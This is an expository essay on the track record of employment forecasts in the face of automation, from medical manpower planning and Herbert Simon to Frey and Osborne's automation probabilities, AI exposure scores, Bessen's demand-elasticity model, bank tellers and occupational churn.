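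A rough forecast can still support a cautious decision. The Institute of Medicine committee accepted that an exact balance was unachievable and preferred too many doctors to too few. GMENAC recommended that no specialty change its number of trainees by more than 20% by 1986, although its own figures implied larger changes. A review published by the Cato Institute criticised GMENAC for departing from its own analysis, but its estimate of how many doctors would be needed was so far off that this restraint was the soundest part of the report. Green and colleagues advise family doctors not to overreact to the latest workforce study, and to avoid claims of shortage or surplus even for moderately distant dates.

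The case for forecasting shortages and surpluses is strongest in medicine, where entry is controlled and training is long, and much weaker in science. OTA concluded that scientists and engineers are adaptable enough for career choices and market forces to correct most imbalances. According to the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, NSF's education directorate came to fund traineeships without formal projections, while the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, kept using them.

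## Forecasts drawn from what machines can do

Manpower planners started from the number of people a country would train. Since 1960, other forecasters, many of them computer scientists, have instead judged what computers and robots will soon be able to do, then inferred which workers employers will stop needing. Either judgment can be right when the other is wrong, so each needs to be scored separately.

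### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon mocked the "criers of alarm" over automation, but in 1960 he also forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He was writing for a book marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school. The book's editors had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, and *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his answer. He thought eyes, hands and legs would be the hardest to replace, and said it would be surprising if machines took more than a decade to match the brain's problem-solving. In another passage, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) dates to the same year, he predicted that within twenty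 years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

The forecast about machines was wrong by decades. No computer of 1970 could solve problems as flexibly as a person, and no firm in 1985 could have replaced all its staff with machines. In a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, Simon still maintained that all his predictions had come true except one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. His timescale was typical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises a database of 95 predictions about AI, in which a clear cluster put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

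Simon's second forecast was that people would keep their jobs anyway. Daniel Bell reported in The New York Review of Books that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will use computers for the arithmetic, and the number of stenographers per thousand employees will rise.

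The example proved wrong. Bookkeeping remained one of the largest office occupations, while dictation machines and personal computers had nearly ended stenography by 2000. Even if the principle is sound, a forecaster who guesses the wrong ratios can pick the wrong occupations. Simon did better on broad kinds of work. He expected people to move into maintenance, design, personal services and management, and added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". American sales jobs grew by 56% in the 1980s, and Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about work have held up remarkably well.

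In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* Simon extended the argument to wages, and Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out his reasoning. An economy makes one good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Each unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r* and the good sells for 1, competition makes costs equal the price:

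w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a unit of output needs 0.5 hours of labour (*a*) and 0.4 units of capital (*b*), and interest is 10%. The wage is then (1 − 0.44) ÷ 0.5 = 1.12. If an invention cuts the labour needed to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 0.56 ÷ 0.4 = 1.40. If it instead cuts the capital needed to 0.3 units, the wage rises to 0.67 ÷ 0.5 = 1.34. Workers gain either way because labour is the only input whose supply is fixed, so firms bid for it until the saving has gone into wages. The one exception Simon allowed was an invention that needed much more capital, which could make capital scarce, push up interest rates and so lower wages.

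That exception matters most if his forecast about machines comes true. If a machine could make the good from 0.8 units of capital and no labour, then at 10% interest the good would cost 0.88 to make and sell for 1. Investors would put money into such machines until lenders could charge 25%. Firms that still employed people would have to pay 25% too, and the wage they could afford would fall to (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1.00. The economist Benjamin Moll made a related objection in a comment on the Digitopoly post, noting that the result fails when the supply of capital does not respond freely to the interest rate.

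Employment figures give Simon's second forecast limited support. The number of Americans in work rose from about 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985. Bell cited an early survey of ten federal agencies, where new data-processing machines affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2% of those, about 32 people, lost their jobs. But Simon had claimed that people would stay employed even alongside machines that could do everything, and the machines of those years could do very little, so we cannot judge from this record whether he was right about that case.

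Simon was too optimistic about income. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he forecast an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, doubling every twenty years, or growing 3.5% a year. American output per head has grown by roughly 2% a year. If incomes had grown at that rate, the average in 1986 would have been about $10,400, so his forecast for that year was about 35% too high.

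### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Simon relied on his own judgement of computers. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, tried to turn such judgements into a number for every occupation. They matched O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation, to official employment figures. This gave them 702 occupations, covering 97% of American jobs in 2010.

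They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given plenty of data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, and 37 of the 70 got a 1.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O*NET ratings that stood for three "bottlenecks", meaning abilities they expected machines to lack for a decade or two:

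| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate from these ratings a hidden quantity *f*, the "automatability" of an occupation. A standard formula converts *f* into a probability:

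probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives 0.5 and an *f* of 0.85 gives 0.7. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which lets one rating matter only when another is high. They checked it a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and testing it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that they were true.

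Finally, they called a probability above 0.7 "high risk" and one below 0.3 "low risk". This put 47% of American employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

### The critics and the authors' defence

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, attribute most of the problems to the hand labels. The Oxford group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though O*NET lists interviewing workers and conferring with company officials among their tasks. The group also labelled jobs on the assumption that data were available, though gathering information is a large part of many jobs. Coelli and Borland add that technology experts may overrate what their own technology will do. They also thought that interpreting a firm's records was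 beyond AI, but this objection has weakened since 2019 because language models can now read accounts and comment on them.

Frey and Osborne called dexterity a bottleneck to automation, but in their results occupations that need more of it have higher probabilities of automation. Coelli and Borland find a similar but weaker pattern with simpler models, so they suspect the training labels rather than the classifier. Sewing machine operators and sheet metal workers, for example, were both labelled 1, meaning automatable.

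The choice of 0.7 as the threshold also does much of the work. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share for employees at other thresholds, leaving out the self-employed:

| Threshold for "high risk" | Share of employees above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, modelled how those tasks related to the 2013 probabilities, and calculated a probability for each worker. They estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Coelli and Borland found that the gap between 47% and 9% came mainly from the survey's coarse categories, which combine occupations into 39 groups and so average away most of the very high probabilities. Both estimates also depend on the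 same 70 labels.

Frey and Osborne wrote in their paper that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" of employment. They looked only at what machines could take over and left aside any new jobs. They repeated this in the 2017 journal version, adding that they had not estimated how many jobs would actually be automated. Their 47% figure was therefore not meant as a forecast of unemployment. But the same paper describes the probabilities as a rough timeline and expects computers to replace people in the riskiest occupations "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to treat it as a forecast.

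After language models spread, Frey and Osborne wrote a reappraisal in which they accepted that AI had made inroads into creative and social tasks but still expected in-person work to be hard to replace. This was a change from 2013, when they had thought machines unlikely to automate highly creative occupations in the coming decades. They had, however, correctly expected that algorithms would eventually write programs to a human's specification.

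### What an undated score can be held to

"The Future of Employment" gave no firm date for its 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, so the estimate cannot be checked against the number of jobs actually automated. Its "perhaps a decade or two" runs to 2033, and the claim concerns what machines could do, so 47% of a country's jobs might be automatable even if none had been automated. The 47% counts jobs in occupations whose probability of automation is above a threshold. Weighting every job by its occupation's probability instead implies that more than half of all employment will prove automatable.

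The ranking is easier to test. If the probabilities are a rough timeline, employment should fall, or at least grow more slowly, first in occupations with probabilities near 1. Coelli and Borland tested this on American employment from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points more slowly over the five years than those with a probability of 0, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance. High-risk occupations as a group grew by about 7%, against 11% for the others. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, nearly doubled to more than two million.

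The scores also added little to economists' usual approach, which sorts jobs by whether they are manual or cognitive and whether they are routine, meaning that they follow explicit rules. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for those categories, the gap between probabilities of 0 and 1 shrank to 2.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. Atalay, however, found that the scores improved on the BLS projections for the 2010s. The two findings are compatible, because BLS seems to have underrated the decline of routine work, and a score that mostly identifies routine work would correct for that.

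### The occupations that experts named

Writers on automation usually named specific occupations rather than relying on probabilities alone. In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel tracked employment in 27 occupations that widely cited works had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment in all occupations and almost exactly as fast as BLS had projected. Results for individual occupations varied widely.

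| Occupation | Growth BLS projected, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 22% | 49% |
| Customer service representatives | 18% | 32% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 14% | 30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 13% | 9% |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 3% | 1% |
| Cashiers | 4% | 3% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
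| All occupations | 10% | 7% |

The alarmists were most clearly wrong about fast food. After a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine in 2012 that could make 350 hamburgers an hour, some writers thought the industry might cut its staff by a quarter to a half by about 2030. By 2018, robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for 16 years, but the number of maids and housekeepers had fallen by only 0.3%.

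Most of the occupations that shrank had already been affected by older technology. Handel finds that ten occupations earlier computers had hardly affected grew by 14%, while 17 that they had affected grew by under 3%. He also doubts that automation explains every decline. BLS analysts attribute the halving of telemarketing jobs mainly to do-not-call registers and caller ID, and the fall in programmers mostly to work moving abroad. The decline in telemarketing is therefore weaker evidence for the 2013 scores, even though they correctly identified the occupation as at risk.

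Handel also worked out how unusual a loss of 47% in twenty years would be. An occupation would have to shrink by about 25% in each decade, and between 1999 and 2018 only 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast. Occupations that lost more than 45% of their workers over the whole period lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8% of the 1999 total. This is good evidence against imminent mass job loss, but it is an unfair test of Frey and Osborne because it treats their share of jobs at risk as a forecast decline.

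Handel's figures stop in 2019, and parts of his study were soon out of date. He wrote that programs written by AI often failed or needed human correction, which limited their use. Within a few years programmers were using AI coding tools every day. Employment of translators and customer service representatives, two of the fastest-growing occupations in his table, has since started to decline.

### Radiologists

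In a well-known 2016 forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. He said that within five years, or perhaps ten, computers would read medical images better than radiologists. A paper in a leading radiology journal included a similar warning, that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

The BLS data that Handel used for other occupations did not count radiologists separately, so he used American Medical Association figures instead. The number of radiologists working mainly in patient care rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors in patient care fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, but it had been falling slowly since 2010, before the breakthroughs in image recognition. By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record of about 1,200 training posts in diagnostic radiology,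 and radiologists' average pay was around $520,000, about 50% more than ten years earlier.

Hinton's claim about machines has held up better than his advice. Handel reports many studies in which AI matched or beat radiologists at interpreting images. But reading images is only part of a radiologist's work, and demand for scans has grown. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

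Even if that defence is accepted, the advice was poor. Rosenthal's practical test is whether perfect information would have changed the decision. A doctor who ignored Hinton and entered radiology in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s, into one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. A hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of staff. The ten years he allowed end in 2026, and a forecast of no change in the number of radiologists would have been much closer than his.

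### Truck drivers

Truck driving seemed more likely to be automated, since it is a single task done on mapped roads. Frey and Osborne expected most workers in transport and logistics to be in the first wave of automation and described forklifts and cargo-handling vehicles as "imminently automatable". The United States had about 615,000 operators of forklifts and similar vehicles in 2018, and slightly more a year later. It had 1.80 million heavy truck drivers in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and about 2.2 million by 2024.

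Forecasters who assumed that long-haul driving was the whole job also overstated how many people were exposed to automation. Some estimates counted three million drivers of all kinds, including sales workers who drive. Handel counts about 1.7 million employees who drive heavy trucks, and some of them drive cement mixers and other vehicles that never make the long motorway runs best suited to automation.

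Driverless trucks arrived later than their promoters had promised, and have carried commercial freight on a few highway routes in the American South-West since 2025. Even a thousand such trucks, each doing the work of two drivers, would replace about one American heavy truck driver in a thousand. Employment figures therefore can't yet show how driverless trucks will affect the occupation, but anyone who avoided the job in 2013 because they expected it to vanish soon missed at least a decade of work.

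### Exposure scores against recent employment

Since language models appeared, researchers have mostly given occupations exposure scores rather than asking whether a machine could do a whole job. In 2026 the labour economist Gad Levanon tested two of the most widely used scores. One, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, links AI's abilities to those an occupation needs. The other, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, estimates which tasks a language model could speed up.

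Levanon used employment data from a BLS survey of about 1.1 million workplaces to compare 2015–19 with 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years. An occupation's growth depends partly on the industries it is found in. The number of bank clerks, for example, may fall only because banks are shrinking. He therefore estimated the effects of occupation and industry together and kept the part specific to the occupation, measured relative to the average job. Twenty-nine groups of white-collar occupations were spread over enough industries to compare.

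If exposure led to job loss, more exposed groups should have grown more slowly, so exposure and growth should be clearly negatively correlated. For 2023–25 Levanon found correlations of +0.28 for the Felten score and +0.05 for the Eloundou score. With only 29 groups, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.37 in either direction, so neither figure differs reliably from zero or shows that exposed occupations grow faster. Both are compatible with a weak negative relation, but not with the strong one that a useful forecast of job loss would need.

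The zero average hides large movements in opposite directions:

| Occupation or group | Yearly growth, 2015–19 | Yearly growth, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

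Customer service representatives matter most, because there are 2.9 million of them. At −4.2% a year, their employment would fall by about a third in ten years relative to the average job. Employment of managers and lawyers, who rank near the top on the Felten score, kept growing.

Levanon attributes the pattern to how far employers can reduce a job to a process they can specify and check. If software takes over a records clerk's codifiable tasks, little of the job remains, whereas a manager still has to persuade people and answer for the outcome. Computing jobs fit his explanation. Programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, declined, while software developers, who design the programs, grew by about 2% a year. But he developed this explanation after seeing which occupations had shrunk, and he concedes that his account of the secretaries is conjecture.

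His data can't prove that technology caused the declines, since work moving abroad or a change of job title would look the same. They also can't separate the effect of generative AI from the general slowdown in white-collar hiring. A reader's comment on his article suggests that firms hired too many office staff between 2020 and 2022 and were bound to cut back. The survey pools three years of responses, so the latest figures contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026. Levanon argues that such lags make his estimates a minimum. However, the survey leaves out freelancers, which overstates job losses because a designer who goes independent counts as a lost job. The method covers about 46% of employment and excludes most of health care and education.

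Defenders of exposure scores can reply that the scores were not designed to predict job loss. Eloundou and colleagues said that their score does not separate tasks where AI replaces a worker from tasks where it helps one, and BLS attaches a similar warning to its exposure categories. Levanon accepts that the scores may still show which jobs AI will change. This defense does not cover the forecasts that people have based on the scores. The same limitation also affects studies that find no link between exposure and employment and conclude that AI has had no effect, since large losses among clerks and gains among managers can cancel out. Studies of young workers since 2022 partly avoid this problem by comparing age groups within the same occupations.

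The older score appears to fit the same data better. Across all major occupational groups in 2023–25, Levanon found the steepest decline in office and administrative support, and slight declines in production and transport. Frey and Osborne had put all three groups in their first wave. Arts and media had the second-steepest decline, although the creative bottleneck was supposed to protect such work.

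Levanon also expects the numbers of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to start declining within two to three years. They were still growing or roughly flat when he made the forecast, so readers will be able to check it. In 2013 the Oxford group had labelled claims adjusters and cost estimators fully automatable. A decline by 2029 would come sixteen years after that label but within the two decades that Frey and Osborne allowed.

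## Why employment departed from the forecasts

Scores for what machines can do don't measure how much more people buy when a machine makes something cheaper. How much more they buy largely determines whether an occupation gains or loses workers as it becomes more productive. Economists have estimated this response for a few industries, over periods as long as two centuries.

### Productivity, prices and jobs

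The number of workers in an occupation is its output divided by output per worker. For small changes, therefore,

growth in jobs = growth in output − growth in output per worker

Suppose that wages stay the same and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to their customers. The price then falls as fast as productivity rises. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If productivity grows by g, purchases grow by e × g, and so

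growth in jobs = (e − 1) × g

For large changes, these growth rates are natural logarithms. If output per worker rises by 40%, g is ln(1.4), or 0.336. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment grows by 0.168 in logarithms, which is 18%. If demand responds less, with an elasticity of 0.5, the same productivity gain reduces employment by 0.168, or 15.5%.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen derives this formula and uses it to dispute the common argument that rapid progress in computing must destroy jobs. If e is above 1, faster progress creates jobs faster, so a forecaster who knows only how quickly a technology is improving can't tell whether employment will rise or fall.

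Labour is rarely an industry's only cost. If wages are a share s of costs, a rise of g in output per worker cuts the price by only about s × g. Growth in jobs is then about (s × e − 1) × g, where e is the price elasticity of demand, so an industry where wages are half of costs needs an elasticity above 2 to add workers. Rising incomes and a growing population also raise purchases, whatever happens to the price. But if a machine does all the work of an occupation, cheaper output creates no jobs in it.

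### Cloth, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills that wove broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and steelworks employed over 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. Bessen attributes most of the loss to technology and changing demand, and some of it, especially since the mid-1990s, to trade. But both industries had earlier added workers for decades while their productivity rose quickly. In cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies about three times as much labour.

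Bessen made what he calls very rough estimates of the elasticity of demand at the start and end of each industry's record. The table applies the formula to each estimate, for a 10% rise in output per worker.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
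| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

Bessen explains the fall in elasticity with an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer of the 1840s. Buyers value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a modest one for curtains. In a hypothetical example, cloth has uses worth up to $10 a yard, and each one-dollar band of value contains uses for 1,000 yards. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Labour is the only cost, and a weaver earns $80 a week.

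| Price per yard | Yards bought a week | Yards per weaver | Weavers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 4 |
| $5 | 5,000 | 16 | 313 | 1 |
| $2 | 8,000 | 40 | 200 | 0.25 |
| $1 | 9,000 | 80 | 113 | 0.11 |

Productivity improves at every step, but the number of weavers rises until the price reaches $5 and falls after that. Once people have cloth for nearly every use, they buy little more when the price falls.

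Bessen fitted a smoother version of this curve to purchases per head in the three industries, and it accounted for at least 98% of the variation. The employment figures he calculated from it closely match the real ones, except in the Great Depression, in car plants during the Second World War, and after imports took part of the market. But he had two centuries of sales to fit the curve to. A forecaster in 1900 would have seen a growing textile industry and had no way of knowing how near the turning point was.

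Falling prices probably played a substantial part in the rise and fall of factory work, which economists had usually attributed to rising incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per head rose thirtyfold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, and the price of cloth fell accordingly.

Leontief and Duchin's model took final demand as given, which in effect set its elasticity to zero. A forecaster today could do better by starting from the elasticity of the recent past. Bessen thinks elasticity changes slowly enough for this to be a fair guide for ten or twenty years where new software does the same kind of work as the old. He is less confident about entirely new products, and notes that predictions of technological unemployment have reliably missed them.

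### Losing tasks and losing the occupation

The formula holds only for partial automation, so it matters how often machines take over a whole job. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. Others disappeared for lack of demand, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because newer technology made the technology they used obsolete, as with telegraph operators. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, there were 32 occupations in the first group and five in the second.

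Even elevator operators, whose entire job could be done by a machine, took decades to disappear. According to ITIF, self-service elevators date from the 1920s, but the number of operators kept growing to 114,473 in 1950 and did not reach practically zero until about 1990. A forecaster who recognized in 1925 that the job could be automated, and therefore predicted that employment would soon fall, would have been wrong for a generation.

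Bessen's count offers limited reassurance, because an occupation can remain in the census after losing most of its workers. ITIF reports that the United States had 57% fewer telephone operators in 2015 than in 2000. Census categories also hide small trades. Tens of thousands of boys and young men set up pins in bowling alleys until machines replaced them, and the count leaves out that loss.

Bessen's earlier paper, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), made the same distinction against Frey and Osborne. None of the 37 occupations they had labelled fully automatable had been completely automated three years later, though three years is too short for a fair test of a claim about "a decade or two". His statistical evidence is stronger. He compared detailed American occupations from 1980 to 2013 and found that, at the average level of computer use, employment grew 1.7% a year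 faster than it would have without computers. But an occupation's employment growth was lower when other workers in the same industry used computers more, and the net gain was only about 0.45% a year. Causation may also partly run the other way, since employers had more reason to buy computers for growing occupations.

Technology can move work from one occupation to another. Designers used to draw a page and send it to typesetters, who pasted it up and corrected it. Desktop publishing software let designers do this themselves, so the number of typesetters fell and the number of designers rose. Anyone who listed typesetters among the jobs at risk was right, but a list of threatened jobs leaves out the growth in the number of designers.

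*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) tests over a much longer period whether the number of an occupation's tasks that a technology affects matters for employment. The researchers used a language model to describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade since 1850, then measured how closely the wording of new patents matched them. Occupations whose tasks matched the patents closely on average later lost employment. Among occupations with the same average, those in which the match was concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could spend the time they saved on the rest of the job. For example, an expense-reporting program does very little of an economist's job, whereas automatic telephone switching did nearly all of an operator's.

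Their findings are similar in every period except 1880–1920, when the census was redefining many occupations. A modern program reconstructed the task descriptions for old work, so the results for early decades deserve less weight. They also found that new technology aimed at dealing with people had no consistent link with employment. An exposure score that gives only an occupation's average would miss the concentration effect.

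### Bank tellers and cash machines

For about a decade, bank tellers were economists' favourite example of partial automation. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) put the number of machines at over 400,000. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

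People often tell this story as if the new branches had more than made up for the machines. Bessen's own figures give a slightly different result for urban branches:

(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

Urban bank branches would have had about 7% fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, whereas a forecaster who assumed a fixed number of branches would have expected 35% fewer. The extra branches offset most of the saving in labour, so growth elsewhere must explain why the national total held up. Cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches, because states and Congress were also lifting restrictions on branch banking in those years.

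Teller employment was starting to fall as the example became famous. The Brookings Institution's *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* emphasized that the 472,000 tellers in 2018 were over 10% more than in 2000, but there had been 520,000 in 2014. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page gives 339,200 for 2025. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, counts only full-time tellers and finds a steeper fall, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022.

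Oks attributes the fall in teller jobs to mobile banking. Cash machines did part of the teller's work, but banks still relied on branches, and phones later let customers bank without one. The Richmond Fed (2025), part of the US central bank, reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, or about 22%. On the wider count in the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, teller jobs fell by nearly 30% after 2010. If each branch had kept the same number of tellers, closures alone would explain roughly three-quarters of that loss. The timing fits Oks's explanation, since cash machines were widespread long before the decline. Most closures were also in richer areas that took up digital banking early. Mergers probably contributed, but banks had been merging for decades while the number of branches was still rising.

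The reversal also shows a limit of the demand formula. Bessen's model assumes that no close substitute for the product becomes much cheaper. Banks opened more branches because branches had become cheaper, but people wanted fewer branches at any price once they could bank on their phones.

BLS correctly projected that the number of bank tellers would fall, but underestimated how fast. According to Metro's newspaper article *Why bank tellers won't become extinct any time soon*, BLS projected a fall from 520,000 tellers in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024. That was about 140,000 above the 2025 figure, while a forecast of no change would have been about 180,000 too high, which gives the projection a skill of roughly 0.2. The article reasonably defended the projection with a 2016 survey in which 84% of account holders had spoken to a teller in a branch during the past year and only 38% had used mobile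 banking. Bankrate (2019), a consumer finance website, reports that BLS next projected a decline of about 8% between 2016 and 2026, and that teller numbers had already fallen by that much a year after the forecast.

BLS now projects that bank teller employment will fall 13% between 2025 and 2035. It expects branches to keep closing and the remaining tellers to serve several branches at once through video kiosks. If employment kept falling at its 2014–25 pace, it would drop 32%.

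### Jobs that nobody had named

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller collected the new job titles that the US census added to its lists in each decade after 1940. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A 1940 list of occupations could not have included these jobs, so a forecaster who started from such a list and removed the jobs machines might do was bound to end with too few.

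They also matched the job titles to patents, to learn where new work comes from. As Deming and colleagues summarise it, inventions that let workers in an occupation produce more or different things lead to new titles and more employment, while inventions that replace what the workers already do reduce employment. From 1940 to 1980 factory workers were highly exposed to inventions that replaced their work, and office clerks to inventions that let them produce more or different things. Over the same decades, factory work shrank as a share of employment and clerical work grew.

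Employers sometimes give old jobs new titles, so a new title is not always a new job. ITIF, which looked at whole occupations instead of titles, found much less new work. Its staff judged for each occupation and decade whether technology had created or eliminated jobs. They found no decade between 1850 and 2010 in which technology directly created more jobs than it eliminated, and they found that between 2010 and 2015 technology created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated.

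ITIF has a simple argument for why this had to be so. No firm would buy a machine if building it took as much labour as it saved, so machine makers can't employ everyone their machines displace. The saving reaches customers as lower prices or workers as higher pay, and they spend it on other things. In the 1960s four familiar occupations accounted for 56% of net job growth: building cleaners, freight and stock movers, household maids and secretaries. ITIF campaigns for faster innovation, and sorting jobs by cause took considerable judgement, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on the sorting.

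The two studies can be reconciled because most new titles are specialities within older occupations, so the titles can multiply while the occupations stay familiar. This helps forecasters somewhat, because an official projection for "engineers" already covers kinds of engineer that don't yet exist. Jenkins and Sherman, like Rifkin, made no such allowance. They counted the jobs that computers might remove and gave little weight to how people would use the money saved.

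### How fast the mix of jobs has changed

Deming and colleagues measured how quickly these gains and losses added up by sorting American workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 occupational groups and calculating the churn between them in each decade since 1880.

Occupational change peaked between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars took over from railways. Clerical and professional work grew rapidly. One explanation for the calm of 1990–2017 is that the largest declining occupations had already lost most of their share of employment by the 1990s. Farming's share fell by 20% to 25% in each decade, but a 20% fall subtracts eight points from a share of 40%, as in 1880, and only 0.6 points from a share of 3%, as in 1970.

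New technology also takes a long time to reach most workplaces. Thomas Edison made his light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only 3% of American homes had electric light, and in the early 1920s only half of factory capacity ran on electricity. Steam-powered factories clustered their machines around heavy driveshafts, and owners had to rearrange the whole building to benefit from electric motors. Forecasters from Simon to Jenkins and Sherman expected the change to be complete within their own working lives.

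ITIF's series goes back to 1850 and also ends in a calm. Using the occupational categories of 1950, it puts churn at over 50% in the two decades after 1850, above 25% in each decade from 1920 to 1980, about 20% in the 1980s and 1990s, and 14% in the 2000s. Its short definition of churn, jobs gained plus jobs lost, would count ordinary growth of the workforce as churn, but the published series first subtract that growth from each occupation's. The main series then has a simple relation to Deming and colleagues' measure, if both use the same categories:

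ITIF churn = (1 + growth of total employment) × churn in shares

If occupations' shares of employment shift by a total of 20 percentage points in a decade, ITIF's measure is 28% when employment grows by 40%, as it did in the nineteenth century, and 21% when employment grows by 5%. Slower workforce growth therefore accounts for part of the long decline in ITIF's series.

ITIF's lowest figure for churn, 6% for 2010–15, covers only half a decade. With the 2010 occupational categories, which include newer kinds of work, the figure is 10%, compared with 18% for the whole of the 2000s. If the changes of 2010–15 had continued at the same pace, churn in the 2010s would have been slightly higher than in the 2000s. ITIF was right that the labour market of 2015 was calm by historical standards, but its figures are weak evidence that churn was still falling.

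Deming and colleagues see four signs that a stable period in the labor market has ended. Employment grew in low-paid and well-paid occupations and shrank in the middle between 2000 and 2010, but from 2016 to 2022 the low-paid and middle groups each lost about two percentage points of total employment, while the well-paid group gained more than four. Low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing after 2010. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, with computer occupations accounting for about 60% of the increase. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added 19 million jobs.

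Retail fits a technological explanation best. Output per hour in the sector has recently grown by 4% to 5% a year, about twice the average, as it did in factories when they were cutting jobs. Related jobs grew, with the number of light delivery drivers rising by 29% in the same ten years and the number of stockers and order fillers rising from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. The main explanation offered for the stall in service work is rising wages.

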